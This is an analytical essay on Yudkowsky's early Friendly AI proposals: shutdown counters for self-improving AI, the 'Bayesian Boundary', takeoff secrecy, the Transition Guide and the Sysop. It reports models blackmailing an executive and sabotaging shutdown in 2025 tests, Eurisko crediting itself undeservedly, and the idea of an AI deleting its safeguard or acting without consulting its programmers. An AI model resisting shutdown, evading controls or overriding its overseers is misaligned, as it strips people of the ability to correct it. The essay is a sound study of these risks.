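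Lenat kept Eurisko's code to himself, and according to the discussion site LessWrong, it became public only after he died in 2023. When a post on the site, *Let's reimplement EURISKO*, proposed rebuilding the program, one commenter was glad that the original was unavailable. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* reported that Yudkowsky was worried too, and suggested trying to win the same game by ordinary methods instead. If that worked, the victories would be weaker evidence that Eurisko was close to anything dangerous.

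### Counting improvements

According to Yudkowsky, a takeoff becomes possible once an AI has enough computing power and is good enough at rewriting its own code. Neither condition depends on how much its programmers have taught it about human welfare, so a takeoff could begin before the safety work is finished. He expected delay to make this worse, because computers would keep getting faster and a less intelligent AI would then be able to take off. He proposed a controlled ascent, a temporary pause in the AI's self-improvement so that its programmers can catch up.

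For a primitive AI, he considered this an ordinary programming job. He imagined a system much like Eurisko that makes 1,000 improvements to itself on a normal day. Each new rule or successful adjustment to a setting counts as one improvement. In the simplest version, if the system makes 50,000 improvements within 24 hours, a counter alerts the programmers and shuts it down. The counter has to check the total after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve itself a great deal in an hour.

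A better version counts the improvements made since the programmers last validated the system, meaning they looked it over and pressed a switch to confirm that it still seemed all right. If they do this at the end of every working day, the count normally stays near 1,000, and a two-week holiday for all of them raises it to only 14,000. This version also detects some rises that the simpler one misses. A system making 40,000 improvements a day never reaches 50,000 within 24 hours, but if nobody validates the system, the count passes 50,000 on the second day.

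Yudkowsky thought an immediate shutdown at 50,000 improvements was too extreme, so he spread the response over several steps. The programmers get an early warning at 10,000. At 50,000, the AI stops trying to improve itself but stays awake and calls for the programmers. Some automatic learning may continue, so he allowed another 1,000 improvements before the AI saves its state and shuts down at 51,000. For an AI that can follow these steps as goals but does not yet know all its own code, he added an emergency shutdown at 51,050, which works even if the AI ignores the earlier steps.

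### How long the programmers have

Suppose the programmers validate the system at six in the evening and go home. The AI is making 42 improvements an hour, its normal pace, but the rate now doubles every hour. The table compares this with a rate that doubles every month, again with nobody validating.

| Unvalidated improvements | Response | Rate doubles every hour | Rate doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
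| 10,000 | Early warning | After 7 hours 23 minutes | After 9 days |
| 50,000 | Self-improvement stops | After 9 hours 41 minutes | After 33 days |
| 51,000 | Shutdown | 1 minute 43 seconds later | 11 hours later |
| 51,050 | Emergency shutdown | 5 seconds later | 33 minutes later |

In the fast case, the AI passes the first threshold after about ten hours, at 3:41 a.m. If it fails to stop, it reaches the second in under two minutes, before a programmer could wake up and reach a keyboard. The programmers' best chance to act during the rise is in the more than two hours between the early warning and the first threshold. After that, they depend on safeguards already installed. If those fail and the doubling continues until 9:00 a.m., the team will return to an AI that has made nearly two million improvements, more than five years' worth at the normal pace.

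The gap between the thresholds is measured in improvements, so a faster takeoff leaves less time between them. People could only guess how fast a takeoff would be. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel noted that some people who believed in a hard takeoff expected it to last minutes or hours, while others expected it to last years.

A slow rise creates a different problem. If the rate of improvement doubles every month and the programmers validate every evening, they will not trigger the pause for more than five months, and by then they will be approving tens of thousands of changes a day. Yudkowsky imagined a team that lets the system run at 10,000 improvements an hour, watching with interest and validating repeatedly. That is nearly three a second, too many to read. The team would be approving the system based on how it looked overall, and an AI with a hidden flaw might look fine.

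Yudkowsky also recognized that a simple counter measures how many improvements an AI makes but not how important they are, and that an AI might reach general intelligence before making 50,000 of them. He still recommended the counter for every self-improving system, guessing that it provided 90 per cent of the possible benefit for 10 per cent of the effort. That recommendation is reasonable for a device that takes so little effort, as long as nobody mistakes it for proof that the system is safe.

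In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) pursued a similar aim without expecting a guarantee. They wanted the early stages of self-improvement to be fairly slow, with close human involvement. This has an advantage over a late pause because programmers can teach the AI as it develops instead of trying to catch up with one that has already changed.

### Why the AI has to agree

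A hidden shutdown works only on an AI that does not notice it. Yudkowsky expected a more mature AI to realise that it had been off for eight hours, or that it could no longer improve itself. It might then mistake the safeguard for a bug and delete it. Once an AI can notice the shutdown, it needs a reason to want the pause.

He based the reason for limiting growth on the AI's own goals. A Friendly AI improves itself because it expects to become better at helping people, but if it changes too much without human guidance, it may become worse at this or even harmful. So once it has made 50,000 unvalidated improvements, further growth should become slightly undesirable. In his example, the value of growth falls from +1,000 to −100 at that point, then to −10,000 past 51,000 improvements. Earlier improvements keep their value, so the AI doesn't try to undo them.

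Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI would accept this reasoning. If someone asked it to assess another AI of the same design, it would see that the other AI was new and untested, and recommend precautions. It should reach the same verdict about itself, because it would lack the human tendency to make exceptions for oneself. If there is a real chance of an AI going wrong, a precaution is worth having when it would greatly hinder an AI that has gone wrong and only slightly hinder a Friendly one. The AI might even help design precautions, such as a readable log of its thoughts kept in storage it cannot alter. If a later version decided to deceive the programmers, the log would record that decision before the deception began.

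He conceded that an AI that has already stopped being Friendly probably won't care about such rules, while one still Friendly enough to obey them may not need them. He also thought that an AI able to work out on its own why a pause was necessary could probably handle a takeoff of any speed. The AI's agreement is therefore most useful at an intermediate stage, when it can accept its programmers' explanation but could not have thought of it alone. The programmers have to use this stage to install precautions against later failures.

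The programmers may also be wrong. Yudkowsky judged that a failure in the AI was more likely and more disastrous than an error by its programmers, so a young AI should object to a bad instruction but normally follow it. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2003) objected that Yudkowsky's institute had set no rigorous standard for the values that guide an AI until it becomes superintelligent. The institute left the choice of values to "programmers", so a wealthy organisation could choose values that served itself. Controlled ascent does nothing to prevent this, and would give such an organisation more time to build those values into its AI.

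Yudkowsky doubted that programmers could justify a permanent pause to any reasonable mind, even an AI that was willing to wait for a while. He also doubted that they could justify a series of short pauses if the AI concluded that they had lost their nerve. He admitted that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" himself during a controlled ascent.

### The Bayesian Boundary

The pause also has to come early enough for the programmers' advice to be useful. Yudkowsky used the term "Bayesian Boundary" for the point at which an AI can predict everything its programmers might tell it. The name refers to Bayesian probability theory, in which evidence that was already certain to appear doesn't change a belief. Suppose a programmer intends to tell an AI never to relocate a town without asking the residents. If the AI is past the boundary, it already knows what she will type and why, so her message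 teaches it nothing. An AI can reach this point without knowing everything, as long as it understands people well enough to follow the main ideas in their minds.

If a programmer would have given an instruction for good reasons, a well-designed AI will follow it without hearing it, but only if its programmers designed it to care about their reasons. An AI that merely treats their words as evidence about its goals can correct a mistaken goal, but it may have no way to recognize a mistake in the system that forms its goals. Knowing every sentence they could ever say would not help it do so. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the programmers to teach the AI how they had built it and where they might have gone wrong, while they could still change it from the outside. If they succeeded, the AI would make the corrections they would have wanted, including corrections to its own code, once they could no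 longer make those changes themselves.

Until the AI crosses the boundary, it has to consult its programmers, because it cannot predict their answers reliably enough. After that, consulting them is pointless. The AI has to judge for itself when it has crossed, and Yudkowsky recognized that it might decide this too soon. But he thought it would lack the human bias towards overconfidence and be about as likely to underestimate itself as to overestimate itself, so a rule to wait and make sure would provide enough margin.

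Eurisko gives some reason to doubt this. Its self-crediting rule had no human-like vanity, but succeeded because the scoring system rewarded it. Taking undeserved credit is different from overestimating one's own intelligence, but it shows that a flattering error can arise in a machine too. If developers reward an AI for working without help, they may favour versions that decide too early that they no longer need help.

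In a later essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would hold even if takeoff took two years rather than a week. He expected that, by default, researchers with a shallow understanding of their AI would let its values drift as it changed itself. Once it was intelligent enough to improve itself without error, it would make whatever values it then had permanent. He hoped instead that researchers would build an AI with deep insight from the start. A pause helps a team without this insight only if the team can gain it before the pause ends.

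### Keeping a takeoff secret

Stopping the AI at 3:41 in the morning would be easier than working out what to do next, which could take weeks. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky thought the time available would depend on the public. If people were used to the idea of a singularity, and perhaps had much better software for discussing it, a project might be able to continue openly without causing worldwide panic. Otherwise, he wanted the project to keep the takeoff secret.

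Yudkowsky made one exception. His institute hoped to employ an adviser, the "Friendship Evangelist", to help other AI projects with safety. The adviser would stay out of the institute's development work and so could sign confidentiality agreements with its competitors. Yudkowsky thought a project in a takeoff should call this person, who should tell nobody else, including him. As a private citizen, he did not want to know about a singularity in progress if his knowing might ruin it.

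Yudkowsky asked commercial developers to keep their safety work one step ahead of what their AI currently needed, while his institute aimed to stay at least two steps ahead. A company caught by a sudden takeoff would therefore still have a lot of safety work to do, and he accepted that it might need a long pause despite the social risks. Public education could indirectly help prepare the machine, because people who are less likely to panic can give the programmers more time, which the least prepared projects would need most.

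Secrecy also does harm during the pause, because only a few tired people and one adviser can look for mistakes. Goertzel and Pitt argued that a closed project rarely gets as much criticism as one that publishes its code. They distrusted any self-appointed elite that claimed to know what was best for everyone, and pointed out that a member might defect or an outside group might seize the work by force. They admitted that openness was also dangerous, since terrorists could copy the code. But that is mainly a reason not to publish the code, and a project could keep its code private while still telling a government or a panel of outside experts that a takeoff had begun.

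A later forum post, *Self-improving AGI*, defended secrecy on the grounds that nobody could prepare much of the public for self-improving AI and that a successful takeoff did not need public agreement. If the first claim is right, Yudkowsky's condition for allowing openness may never be met.

The public may get little warning even if nobody hides anything. In a more recent discussion, *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, one participant expected progress to look fairly smooth inside AI companies and more abrupt outside them. If a company releases a new model every six months while its research speeds up, its staff see each small advance as it happens, but its customers see a bigger jump with every release.

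## The Transition Guide: a machine to lead humanity across

Controlled ascent would only postpone the day when the AI outgrew its programmers. After that, a successful AI would act on its own judgement, with abilities that nobody else had. Yudkowsky called such an AI the Transition Guide. He thought it should become as powerful as possible, as fast as possible, provided that power would not corrupt it.

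### Two definitions

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* gives two different definitions of the Transition Guide. In the chapter on the subject, the Guide is the hoped-for result of building a Friendly seed AI. It has turned out Friendly, has abilities substantially beyond human ones, and is intelligent enough to influence the world in ways different in kind from anything a human or a group of humans can do. The glossary sets a higher standard, under which the Guide must already have become superintelligent and created nanotechnology, or whatever other tools it needs to perceive what comes after the singularity and handle the transition.

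In Yudkowsky's proposal, the Guide was an AI that would develop nanotechnology and any later technologies safely, work out what comes next, and use these technologies to bring humanity safely through to life after the singularity. The word "guide" is slightly misleading because the AI, unlike most guides, would be going somewhere nobody had been. Yudkowsky also called it humanity's "emissary into an absolute unknown".

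### Where the term came from

The term "Transition Guide" was in use by 18 April 2001, when Yudkowsky (2001) announced a draft for public comment in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*. He had started the draft the previous September as a small part of a longer paper on AI, but it grew to more than twice the length of the rest of that paper. Its table of contents included an interlude called "Of Transition Guides and Sysops". A Sysop is a superintelligence that acts as the operating system of the Solar System, and Yudkowsky thought the Guide might create one or become one.

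On 29 May, Yudkowsky quoted the draft in a message to the Extropians list. Its statement of purpose began "My ultimate purpose in creating transhuman AI is to create a Transition Guide". In version 1.0, which the Singularity Institute released on 15 June, he changed this to the ultimate purpose of transhuman AI in general. He also softened a remark about critics who thought that no Friendly AI would seek great power. In the draft, he wrote that they made this claim "reflexively" and "unconsciously" confused holding power with using it. He removed both adverbs but kept the argument.

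By August the new term was also helping with public relations. Sandberg had warned that talk of a Sysop could make transhumanists look like the mad scientists in films who want a computer to rule the world. Brian Atkins, who worked with Yudkowsky at the institute, replied that it had removed nearly all references to the Sysop from its website months before, and that "The new meme is 'Transition Guide'". The chapter on the Sysop stayed in *Creating Friendly AI*, though. The new name probably sounded less threatening because people choose to hire a guide and can dismiss one, although neither of Yudkowsky's definitions gives humanity that option.

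All known uses of the term "Transition Guide" from 2001 and 2002 refer to a machine. Nobody seems to have applied it to a handbook or a human counsellor, although it would suit either. In June 2002, for example, Goertzel told the SL4 list that Ray Kurzweil was working to help people understand the singularity. Yudkowsky (2002) answered in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* that Kurzweil only wanted to predict it and had no interest in influencing it. Neither called such teaching the work of a Transition Guide.

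### Why intelligence might be enough

Yudkowsky's case for the Guide has five steps:

1. A mind beyond the human level would have decisive power, even without new machines.
2. The first such mind will probably be an AI.
3. That AI will have to decide the future, including how much of the future it should decide.
4. Humans cannot foresee the problems it will meet.
5. It must therefore be complete, and independent of the people who made it.

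Yudkowsky argued that nobody could put an upper limit on the power of a transhuman mind. People may be missing obvious solutions to their problems, he argued, and cannot know how many because they lack the intelligence to see them. He compared the step from human to slightly transhuman intelligence with the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. He regarded very fast thought and very powerful physical technologies, such as nanotechnology, as human guesses about what a transhuman mind would have, and treated them as a lower limit on its power.

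The comparison with *Homo sapiens* supports only part of this. People who lived fifty thousand years ago had much the same brains as people today, but only fire and simple tools. Their descendants came to dominate the planet after thousands of generations of growth in knowledge, technology and population. Judging by that history, greater intelligence is decisive in the long run but may change little at first. Yudkowsky expected an AI to avoid most of the wait because it would think much faster than a brain and could follow many lines of thought at once. But even a very fast mind has to wait for a crop to grow or a clinical trial to finish. And if nobody knows the upper limit of the AI's power, that limit may not be high.

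Yudkowsky's example of a short cut to nanotechnology was protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. In 2001 nobody could reliably predict the shape from the sequence. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI that could solve this problem could obtain nanotechnology as quickly as two kinds of commercial laboratory could fill its orders. One laboratory would make a strand of DNA to the AI's design, and the other would use the DNA to make a protein. The AI would then use the proteins as parts for its first tiny machines.

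AI has since solved the main part of the problem. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the protein shapes in an international contest about as accurately as laboratory experiments. Within two years, DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. In 2024 two of its scientists shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, a pioneer of protein design. AlphaFold helped biologists and drug researchers a great deal, but by late 2026 nobody had used it to create machines that build objects atom by atom.

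AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from a known sequence. An engineer designing a tiny machine has to work in the other direction, finding sequences that will do a certain job and then getting many parts to work together. The designs need testing in a laboratory, and many fail. AlphaFold also depended on experiments, because it was trained on more than 100,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over about half a century.

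Yudkowsky's wording can also be read to mean that the intelligence needed to solve protein folding matters, rather than the solution itself. A general mind that could solve it unaided might also be able to do everything else. AlphaFold does not refute this, because it was a specialised program. But it could not hold a conversation, so its success shows that protein folding was a poor test of general intelligence. It does not refute his larger claim about power either, because he thought a transhuman mind would probably not need nanotechnology to be decisive.

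### Why the machine would have to decide

Yudkowsky thought self-modifying AI was the easiest route to transhuman intelligence. His forecast of which technology would come first has held up well. By 2026 AI had advanced enormously, while nobody had uploaded a human mind or raised an adult's intelligence far beyond the normal range. He was less accurate about the method, because developers produced the leading systems by training them on huge amounts of text and other data rather than starting from a small program that rewrote itself.

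Yudkowsky argued that if a Friendly AI comes first, it will have to choose how much of the future to determine, and that it cannot avoid this choice by doing nothing. If it could cure a disease but held back because it thought people should find the cure themselves, it would be making a choice on behalf of everyone who died in the meantime.

This reasoning assumes that one AI is far ahead of all others. If twenty governments and companies had AIs of about equal strength, the AIs and their owners would have to bargain, and none of them would settle the future alone. Yudkowsky thought a single dominant AI was the most likely outcome, but he also planned for one because cautious engineers design for the most demanding case, as when they build a bridge to carry ten times the expected traffic. An AI that stays Friendly when it has nanotechnology can probably run a city's traffic safely, but the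 reverse might not be true.

Yudkowsky also argued from the stakes. In 2001 about six billion people were alive. In simple arithmetic, a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI that affects all of them is equivalent to the certainty of one that affects six million. Yudkowsky did not think such sums should settle the matter, but he thought designers should consider the stakes as well as the probabilities. The stakes are a good reason to build in a wide margin of safety, but they don't justify letting an AI take as much power as it can, just as an engineer can design a bridge to hold fifteen-ton trucks without wanting them to cross it.

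Designers could not prepare the Guide by listing the problems it would face, because they did not know what they would be. Yudkowsky's deliberately strange list of possibilities included death having moral value, psychic powers, and fairies in the garden. He considered such things fairy tales, but people had warned about the moral value of death, and he wrote that anyone caught unprepared after a warning would deserve to be "drummed out of humanity" for incompetence.

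The Guide therefore had to be complete, which meant handling any question a human could understand, learning to handle it, or at worst admitting that it could not. It also had to be independent of its programmers, because they would be as lost as anyone else after the singularity. That independence extended even to Yudkowsky's favourite ideas. In December 2001 he described the Sysop as a prediction rather than a decision, and left the choice to the first Friendly superintelligence.

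To make such independence possible, Yudkowsky divided the design into content, acquisition and structure. Content is what the AI needs to make a particular decision correctly, acquisition is its ability to learn such things, and structure is what makes it want to learn them. He considered structure the problem unique to Friendly AI. For example, programmers might teach an AI to protect people but forget to mention people who have uploaded themselves. An AI that only follows its instructions might then delete an upload to free memory, whereas one that wants to understand why it should protect people could see that the same reasons apply to uploads.

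If humans cannot foresee the problems, the Guide must be able to think for itself, but it does not follow that it should act without asking. Nobody can check in advance that it will handle unforeseen problems well, which is a reason to keep people involved as the problems appear. Yudkowsky's view that an AI past the Bayesian Boundary has no need to consult its programmers treats their answers only as information, but people also ask questions to get permission. A man who is certain that his mother would agree to sell her house still has to ask her, because the house is hers.

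### Would power corrupt it?

Yudkowsky saw no good reason for the Guide not to race "at maximum speed" to superintelligence and the greatest material power it could get. He expected this to alarm people and attributed their alarm to human evolution. Ancestors who abused power often left more descendants, so humans inherited a tendency to abuse it. Among humans, the only practical way to protect freedom is to make sure nobody has the power to take it away. An AI has no such ancestors, and he considered a fear of minds in general unfounded.

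He also distinguished between having power and using it as a dictator does. An entity with absolute physical power might never use it, and for everyone else it would be as if the entity did not exist. More realistically, it might use its power only in ways that nobody finds objectionable.

Yudkowsky made his recommendation "strictly contingent upon the statement that only humans are corruptible by power". By his own account, his argument for racing fails if a machine can be corrupted too. He called the decision real and serious, and wanted a Friendly AI to be able to make it.

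In his message of 29 May 2001, Yudkowsky gave a different reason for speed. If all the Friendly AIs agreed to slow down, someone would sooner or later create an unfriendly one that refused. A clever Friendly AI might notice this and refuse as well. He also expected news of a slowed-down AI to get out, and policymakers to put off their decisions forever. He thought a project should risk slowing down only if it was seriously unprepared. This argument does not depend on whether power corrupts, but it means that a Friendly AI that refuses to stop because of its rivals would look to its programmers much like an unfriendly one.

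Some critics objected to such power regardless of its holder's character. In June 2002 a member of the Extropians list, arguing against the Sysop, called absolute control "intrinsically evil". Yudkowsky replied by asking whether the laws of physics were intrinsically evil. Physical laws also bind everyone absolutely, but no mind keeps them in force, whereas an AI that could relax a rule and chooses not to is responsible for that rule.

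*Creating Friendly AI* also contains material for a reply to its own premise. In an earlier chapter, Yudkowsky observed that some subgoals are useful for so many final goals that they will appear in a machine even if nobody puts them there. He called them convergent subgoals, and his most obvious example was becoming more effective. Extra computers, money and freedom from interference could help a machine prove theorems or grow wheat. This is also why a machine told only to settle the Riemann hypothesis might turn the Solar System into computing hardware, even if it did not enjoy power and the extra computers improved its results only slightly.

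Yudkowsky recognised exceptions. A machine whose goal is to end its own existence has no reason to survive, and one that has permanently completed its task has no further use for power. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 developed the general idea further, and it became a standard argument in AI safety under the name "instrumental convergence".

Yudkowsky did not think convergent subgoals were a serious problem for Friendly AI, because a subgoal matters only as a means to the final goal. An AI that wants power only to help people has no reason to hurt them to get it. This is correct if the final goal is right, but then the AI is safe because of its goal, and its lack of human vices adds little. An AI with slightly wrong aims may do more harm with every increase in its power, even if power never changes those aims the way it can corrupt a decent official's. So even if only humans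 are corruptible, racing to build the AI is safe only if the programmers got its goals right, and racing leaves them less time to check.

Researchers began testing related behaviour in real AI models in 2025. Anthropic, an AI company, gave sixteen leading language models control of an email account at a fictional firm. In one version, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect themselves, and they knew of no such case in real use. The nonprofit Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when it was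 explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

These experiments concern keeping a position more than gaining one, and they do not show that power changes a model's goals, since none of the models had much power. They also do not establish why the models acted as they did. A model may have reasoned that it could not finish its task after being switched off, or it may have imitated the people and fictional robots in its training data who fight to survive.

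Yudkowsky's premise is doubtful whether the models reasoned their way to this behaviour or imitated it. The first would mean that a machine can cling to power without human drives, and the second that it can acquire those drives without evolving them. His premise suits the AI he had in mind in 2001, which programmers would design piece by piece, much better than it suits one that learns from human writing.

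### Testing the definition

Suppose a Friendly AI is far more intelligent than any human but only gives advice, for example to doctors about cancer and to governments about war. It is a Transition Guide under the definition in Yudkowsky's chapter, because it could influence the world as no group of humans can. Whether it meets the glossary's definition depends on what people do with the advice. If they use it to build the tools that the transition requires, the AI has arguably created those tools through them, but it has not if they ask only about everyday matters.

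An advisory role also limits an AI's power less than it may seem. A president who follows every recommendation has handed over most of the decisions, even if he or she still signs the orders. Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it would not solve this problem, because people would also be relying on the machine's advice about control.

A superintelligent AI might decide to leave human affairs alone. Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to accept power, but he allowed that refusing might be the Friendly decision. An AI that refused would still count as a Guide under the chapter's definition, because it could take power later. It would fail the glossary's definition if humanity needed new tools for the transition and the AI made none. The glossary's definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of "guide", since an AI that does nothing isn't guiding anyone.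 If another laboratory then built an AI with worse goals, the first AI would have to intervene after all or let the other one take over.

An AI that disagrees with its makers about death is a harder case. Yudkowsky wanted to end involuntary death, and wrote that, fairy tales aside, he had never heard a really good argument that death was good. But he also wanted the Guide to know enough philosophy to decide whether he was "massively wrong", his opponents were, or everyone was. The Guide might conclude that he was wrong and that an endless life loses its value.

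Some moral disagreements are disagreements about facts. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there. If the makers' view of death depended on a factual mistake, such as believing that people who live for a thousand years stay happy, the Guide could correct it in the same way.

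Yudkowsky relied on individual choice to handle disagreements about values. Under his working assumption, "volition-based Friendliness", death is wrong only if the person does not want to die. The Guide could think that death is good and explain its opinion, but it could not kill anyone who wanted to live, and it should try to help anyone who asked for a cure for ageing.

Yudkowsky's ideal AI does the right thing even if every programmer is wrong about what that is. A Guide can therefore disagree with its makers and still be a Guide, which makes a faulty one hard to recognise. If it begins to defend death, the programmers cannot tell from the disagreement alone whether it has understood something they missed or has gone wrong. Yudkowsky did require the AI to match the intuitive idea of friendliness, which includes not killing off humans. Programmers could use that requirement to identify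 a murderous AI, though perhaps too late, but not one whose philosophy was subtly mistaken.

### Yudkowsky's later verdict

Yudkowsky often declared his own work out of date. In a note on *The Plan to Singularity*, he warned that much of it had become obsolete since the institute's creation in July 2000. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) updated the part of his theory about what a Friendly AI should aim for. He joked that the new version should last until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then added that the insight had taken only two days.

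Four years later he was much harsher about his earlier thinking. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that in 2001 he had treated Friendly AI as a precaution and had been unsure whether a superintelligence could really turn everything within its reach into paperclips.

He changed his mind while writing a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forces certain outcomes without any intelligence behind it. He saw that, like natural selection and human intelligence, this effect steers the future into a narrow range of possibilities, and that a machine could do the same for any goal someone gave it. Looking again at an AI design of his from 1997, he realised that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing. It would have filled its part of the universe with computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. In the terms of *Creating Friendly AI*, it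 would have pursued the convergent subgoals without any final goal for them to serve.

In a companion essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dated this realisation to late 2002. He wrote that he should have stopped and admitted that he did not yet know how to build a safe AI and was not ready to write code. Instead, he had built careful arguments for going ahead at full speed. The admission was hard to make, partly because other AI researchers respected people who had code or were about to write some.

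He had also told people that if he delayed to work on safety, less careful projects would finish first. He had given a similar reason for moving quickly in May 2001. By 2008 he thought this argument missed the point, because even the best available project might not be good enough. He had accepted in theory that an AI could kill everyone but had not felt that it could really happen, much as a teenager may know about car accidents and still not wear a seat belt.

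Yudkowsky may have remembered his younger self as more careless than he was. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he admitted that he could not stand reading his old writing and was unsure of the order of events. In 2001 he had already listed destroying human bodies to make computing hardware among the outcomes to avoid. He had also advised designers to assume that the first AI to pass the human level must not make even one unrecoverable error.

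Other readers still found the work useful. About ten years after its publication, someone asked on LessWrong whether it was worth reading. According to one reply in the thread, *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, Yudkowsky said no, but several other commenters recommended it. One agreed that it was obsolete, but knew a few people at the institute who thought it made important points not made elsewhere. The reader who least treated it as a blueprint may have got the most from it. This reader praised the chapter arguing that an AI would not resent serving humans, because resentment is a product of human evolution. Yudkowsky used the same reasoning about power, but it works better for resentment, because resentment doesn't help achieve most goals.

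*On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, credited Yudkowsky with developing many of the first arguments about AI risk, but argued that he had made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. His forecast about protein folding and nanotechnology fits that description, but his claim about power fits it less well, because he stated the condition it depended on and wanted the AI to be able to reject it.

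## After the event: the Sysop and the choice offered to each person

Yudkowsky expected that once the Transition Guide had the power to act, it would set up a Sysop, an operating system for the Solar System that would prevent coercion and otherwise let people make their own choices. *Creating Friendly AI* calls this the Sysop Scenario and uses it to describe what guidance might mean for ordinary people after the singularity.

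### The offer

If the takeoff was hard, he expected four steps:

1. The Guide develops nanotechnology by the fastest route available.
2. It builds a Sysop or turns itself into one.
3. The Sysop sweeps the Earth with nanobots, or with whatever smaller machines turn out to be possible.
4. It offers every living person a choice. They can upload and receive a six-billionth share of the Solar System, stay on Earth, or stay for a while to think about it.

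Such a share would have about a third of the mass of Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt, but nearly all of it would be gas inside the Sun. Yudkowsky hoped for "apotheosis", the best world that physical law and individual rights allow, in which everyone could keep growing in mind and character forever. He added that all this might be as wrong as the best guess anyone could have made a million years ago.

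Yudkowsky dismissed the common worry that only the rich could take part. He thought prices might matter in a slow singularity, where people buy one enhancement at a time, but that a person's wealth would make no difference to a superintelligent Friendly AI with nanotechnology. In May 2001, he told the Extropians list that he expected the last tribes of hunter-gatherers to "join the transhuman club the same day I do".

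So nobody would need to prepare to receive the offer, but understanding it would be harder. A hunter-gatherer who has never seen a computer would have to decide whether they would still be the same person if their mind ran on one, a question philosophers disagree about. The Sysop would have to do the teaching that John Smart and others hoped to do in advance. It could take as long as each person liked, since anyone could stay behind and think. But it would be far more persuasive than any human teacher, and its students could hardly tell an honest explanation from a skilful sales pitch.

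### Pedestrians

Yudkowsky used "pedestrian" for someone who chooses to remain human and keep to twentieth-century technology when other choices exist. He got the term from a person who asked to be called Debbie the Roboteer. He liked the comparison with people who walk through rain when they could ride in an air-conditioned car. Pedestrians are slow and uncomfortable, but they still have rights, including the right not to be run over.

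He thought Earth might become their refuge if enough people wanted one. Earth is a tiny fraction of the Solar System's mass, so it seemed fair to him to let them have the planet if at least that fraction of humanity stayed behind. The threshold is very low: the Sun is about 333,000 times as massive as Earth, so 18,000 people out of six billion would be enough. If only the mass of the planets counts, the figure rises to about 13 million.

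The Sysop would keep a presence on Earth too, "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes". It would stop anyone there from founding a society for torturing people, forcibly absorbing the other refugees, or creating an AI on a home computer to torment it. Worley told frightened readers of the *Singularitarian FAQ* that a safe singularity would let them "continue to live Singularity free". Under a Sysop, they could decline to upload and keep their bodies and tools free of the Singularity, but the Sysop would still govern them.

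### Room for new people

An equal division would not stay equal for long, because uploads could copy themselves. In September 2000 Eugene Leitl, another member of the Extropians list, pointed out that the Solar System contains a finite number of atoms. Yudkowsky agreed that minds running a million or a billion times faster than human minds could easily use up all of the Solar System's resources within a few hours.

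For example, suppose an upload thinks a million times faster than a human, and it and all its copies each make a new copy once a day by their own clock. Each of those days lasts less than a tenth of a second for everyone else. After forty doublings, or about three and a half seconds, there are a trillion of them. If the Sysop then redivided the Solar System equally, counting each copy as a person, everyone else would lose more than 99 per cent of what they had.

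Yudkowsky suggested dividing the mass once, among the people alive at the singularity, and treating the shares as property. Anyone who wanted to create a new person would have to give that person a minimum of resources, which he called Minimum Living Space. This might be enough computing power to think at full speed and form new memories until the end of the universe, or until mining probes returned from Alpha Centauri. If a share contained a thousand such minimums, the upload in the example would use up its share during its tenth doubling, in less than a second, and nobody else would lose anything.

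Under the rule, a newcomer who receives only the minimum has a thousandth of what their maker started with, and cannot have children unless somebody gives them more. Yudkowsky offered the idea mainly to show that the problem was solvable and that a Friendly AI would have to be able to think about humanity as a whole.

### The case for a single Sysop

Yudkowsky developed his case for one Sysop by criticising Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Most of its humans are uploads living in "polises", independent societies that each run on a computer perhaps a few metres across. The polises are at peace with one another and with the few biological humans left on Earth. Yudkowsky objected that Egan never explains why. People who are free, immortal and rich may still fight, he argued, and one aggressor is enough to start a war. In the twentieth century weapons had far surpassed defences, and he thought either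 might have the advantage at the limits of technology.

Yudkowsky imagined each new superintelligence founding its own polis, so that people could live under whichever version of Friendliness they preferred. Most of these superintelligences would be good, and a few would be evil but keep to themselves. Sooner or later one would be an aggressor, and it would swallow everyone not already behind another superintelligence's impregnable defences. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up.

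He thought perfect defences would cause an even worse problem, because the rulers of a polis could create trillions of people and torture them, and nobody outside could break in to stop it. He called such a place a "hell polis".

A Sysop would prevent both disasters by running underneath every society. People might still live under many sets of rules, like different "skins" on one operating system, but if someone tried to create a person in order to abuse them, the Sysop would intervene. Yudkowsky doubted that the future would look like this, because this picture did not seem strange enough.

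### What the odds leave out

A calculation shows why he worried about having many superintelligences. If, for illustration, each one had an independent 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor among a hundred would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99^100). Among 300 it would be about 95 per cent. With a single Sysop it would be 1 per cent.

But with a single Sysop, everything depends on one outcome. Whether that is better than having many separate societies depends on how much damage one aggressor can do. The table compares a Sysop with a hundred societies of equal size.

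| | If one aggressor can conquer everyone | If every society can defend itself |
|---|---|---|
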